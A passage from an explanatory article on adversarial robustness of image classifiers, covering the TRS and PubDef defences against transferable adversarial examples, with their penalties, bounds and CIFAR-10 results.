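Two boundaries can be perpendicular almost everywhere and still lie close together. For example, one boundary could zigzag like the teeth of a saw, sloping up and down at 45°, and the other could be the same zigzag shifted sideways by half a tooth. Wherever one slopes up, the other slopes down, so their gradients are at right angles except at the tips. If the teeth are 0.01 high, the boundaries are never more than 0.01 apart vertically, so a step that goes more than 0.01 vertically past one also crosses the other.

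This can only happen if the gradient changes direction quickly over short distances. *TRS* (2021) therefore combines a penalty on gradient alignment with one meant to keep each network's loss smooth. For two networks F and G with losses J_F and J_G, the penalty is

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos\left(\nabla J_F,\nabla J_G\right)\right|+\lambda_b\max_{\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_\infty\le\delta}\left(\lVert\nabla J_F(\hat x)\rVert_2+\lVert\nabla J_G(\hat x)\rVert_2\right)$$

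The λs set the weight of each part. The first part uses the absolute value of the cosine because minimizing the cosine itself would push it towards −1, where the two networks' gradients are exactly opposite and therefore contradictory. The second part searches the neighbourhood of each image for the point where the gradients are longest, then shortens them there. The paper uses gradient length as a substitute for smoothness, which is hard to control directly.

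The table shows what each part adds. It gives an ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks, with the ℓ∞ budget in brackets.

| Penalty during training | One step (0.02) | 50 steps (0.01) | 50 steps (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alignment, and gradient length at the training image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

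The ensemble trained with the alignment penalty alone did best against a single-step attack, but lost all its accuracy to an attack of 50 small steps with half the perturbation limit. The gradient at the original image was evidently a poor guide to the errors nearby, as in the zigzag example.

But these attacks target the whole ensemble, so the zeros don't prove that examples transfer from one member to another. An attacker who knows two networks can step along the sum of their gradients. Even if the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, this step makes 71% as much progress on each network as a step of the same size along that network's own gradient. The 80% transfer rate in Yang and colleagues' test is better evidence about sharing.

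The same geometry appears in the paper's upper limit on transfer. The limit covers targeted attacks of ℓ2 length at most ε, and counts a transfer when both networks give the attacker's chosen label:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\le\;\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ_min is either network's lowest loss for the attacker's label on an unaltered image. S̄ is the highest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any image, and B is an upper bound on the gradients' lengths. A network's gradients at two images a distance t apart differ by at most βt, where β is the smoothness constant. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

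The bracket equals 2 when the gradients point the same way and 1.71, only 15% less, when they are perpendicular. If both average losses are 0.1, ℓ_min is 5, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5, the limit on transfer is 8.0% for parallel gradients and 7.2% for perpendicular ones. Halving the gradients' length would lower the limit to 5.7% even if they stayed parallel.

ℓ_min, B and β are extremes over all images, so for real networks the limit may be too loose to predict a transfer rate. It does show that gradient length and smoothness matter, and in the paper's experiments the smoothness part of the penalty contributed slightly more than the alignment part. But shorter gradients also make each network harder to fool on its own, so some of TRS's success comes from ordinary robustness rather than from moving the networks' errors apart.

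### PubDef's comparison on CIFAR-10

DVERGE and TRS reduce transfer between the members of an ensemble, but an attacker may craft examples on a model outside it. The gradients of three members can be perpendicular to one another and still each have a cosine of 0.58 with the outside model's gradient, as the three edges at a cube's corner do with its diagonal. An ensemble can therefore have almost no transfer between its members and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples from another model.

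Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to defend against an attacker who downloads a public model, uses it to build adversarial examples and sends them to a private model. PubDef trains a single network on ordinary images and on adversarial examples made by projected gradient descent on a few public models. For CIFAR-10, it used four public models: a standard model, one robust to ℓ∞ changes, one robust to ℓ2 changes and one trained to handle corrupted images.

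A network can be trained to resist adversarial examples from several models at once. This was not guaranteed, because resisting one model's examples might have made the network more vulnerable to another's. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained four networks, each to resist examples from a different source. If the defender chose among these networks at random and the attacker chose among the sources, the best strategies on both sides gave an expected accuracy of 73.0%. A single network trained against all four sources reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the source.

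The main test used the same 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms as the cosine measurements. The last column shows each defence's accuracy under the combination of model and attack that lowered it most.

| Defence | Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1% | 49.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
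| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Best white-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |

Frozen TRS, Sitawarin and colleagues' own variant of TRS, trains one network while pushing its gradients away from those of fixed public models. It targets the right models but still scored almost 39 points lower than PubDef. The researchers think training on transferred examples is a more direct way to resist them than changing gradient directions.

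PubDef is accurate on unperturbed images and resists most adversarial examples from other models, but a white-box attack with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. Such a model could not exist if the overlap were unavoidable. However, the 88.6% figure comes from applying one attack to every image. An attacker who could try several of the combinations on each image would do at least as well, and probably better.

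PubDef lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. That seems to conflict with Jetley and colleagues' conclusion that a network can't become insensitive to its vulnerable directions without losing accuracy. But PubDef may rely on different fragile patterns from the ones public models use, which would explain both its high accuracy and its failure under white-box attack. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 76.2%. Under the strongest transfer attack, PubDef scored 50.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.8% for the best adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, the scores were 63.0% and 36.2%.

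### What four source models can cover

PubDef's success is also evidence that the public models' adversarial directions overlap. Its worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% under the four attacks used in training, and it fell only to 88.6% when the attacker could use all 24 models and 11 algorithms. Training on four models could hardly have protected against the other 20 if each had its own adversarial directions. For standard models, this result is more persuasive evidence than the low cosines between their perturbations.

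General robustness could also explain the result, since a network whose decision boundaries are slightly farther from its inputs would resist weakly aligned attacks from any source. PubDef did gain some general robustness. The researchers used HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted class, to search for small perturbations with 1,000 queries (requests to the model for a prediction). The perturbations that fooled PubDef had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.047, compared with 0.028 for the undefended network and 0.154 for the adversarially trained one.

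General robustness can't explain the results of leaving one kind of source model out of PubDef's training. Accuracy under the best transfer attack fell by 5.2 points without the standard source, 8.0 without the ℓ∞ source, 28.5 without the ℓ2 source, and 31.7, to 56.9%, without the corruption-trained source. Each time, the most damaging attack came from the missing kind of model, so PubDef had learned to avoid particular kinds of example. Part of the loss came from having three sources instead of four, since accuracy fell less when the researchers added another source from one of the remaining groups, especially in the corruption case.

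The overlap between groups was also lopsided. Training against the corruption-trained source alone gave over 80% accuracy under attacks from standard models, and training against the ℓ2 source alone did the same for attacks from ℓ∞ models. Swapping the training source and the attack source in either pair gave much lower accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the examples from standard and ℓ∞ models are in effect subsets of those from corruption-trained and ℓ2 models. Several regions that partly contain one another could produce this pattern, but a single region shared by all 24 models would not.

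The choice of sources within each group also mattered. With one random model from each group, accuracy averaged 77.3%. When the random choice could leave groups out, accuracy averaged 62.9%, below the best adversarially trained model. Using all 24 sources instead of the chosen four added only about one point. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the researchers replaced one source after seeing how well the defence resisted examples from all the public models, so the "unseen" models in those tests influenced the training.

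### Attacks that don't start from a public model

An attacker who can query PubDef doesn't need another model's gradients. The Square attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer.

| CIFAR-10 model | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| PubDef | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Best white-box adversarial training | 77.9% | 67.3% |

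PubDef moved the errors to where attacks built on public models miss them, but a direct search can still find most of them. Adding random noise to each query makes the search harder. With a noise level of 0.02, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries, about one point more than the adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also reduced PubDef's accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%, and its lead over the adversarially trained model on those images from 10.8 points to 3.9.

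Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined attacker could collect data, train a private source model and perhaps get past the defence. A second PubDef model, trained from different initial weights, would be an especially useful source model for testing this. If adversarial examples made on it fooled the first PubDef model, the training would have moved the shared region instead of separating the models.

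The PubDef scores also reflect only the attacks available at the time, the newest of which date from 2022. They don't cover OPS, the 2025 attack that did so well between standard networks at a large budget. Wang and colleagues used OPS in their 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities, but they tested individual robust classifiers and purifiers, not PubDef, DVERGE or TRS, so their results don't show whether the 88.6% would hold against OPS. They argue that developers should make "vulnerability diversity" a security goal alongside the robustness of each model. For example, they warn that a system that switches at random between several defences gains little if one adversarial example fools them all.
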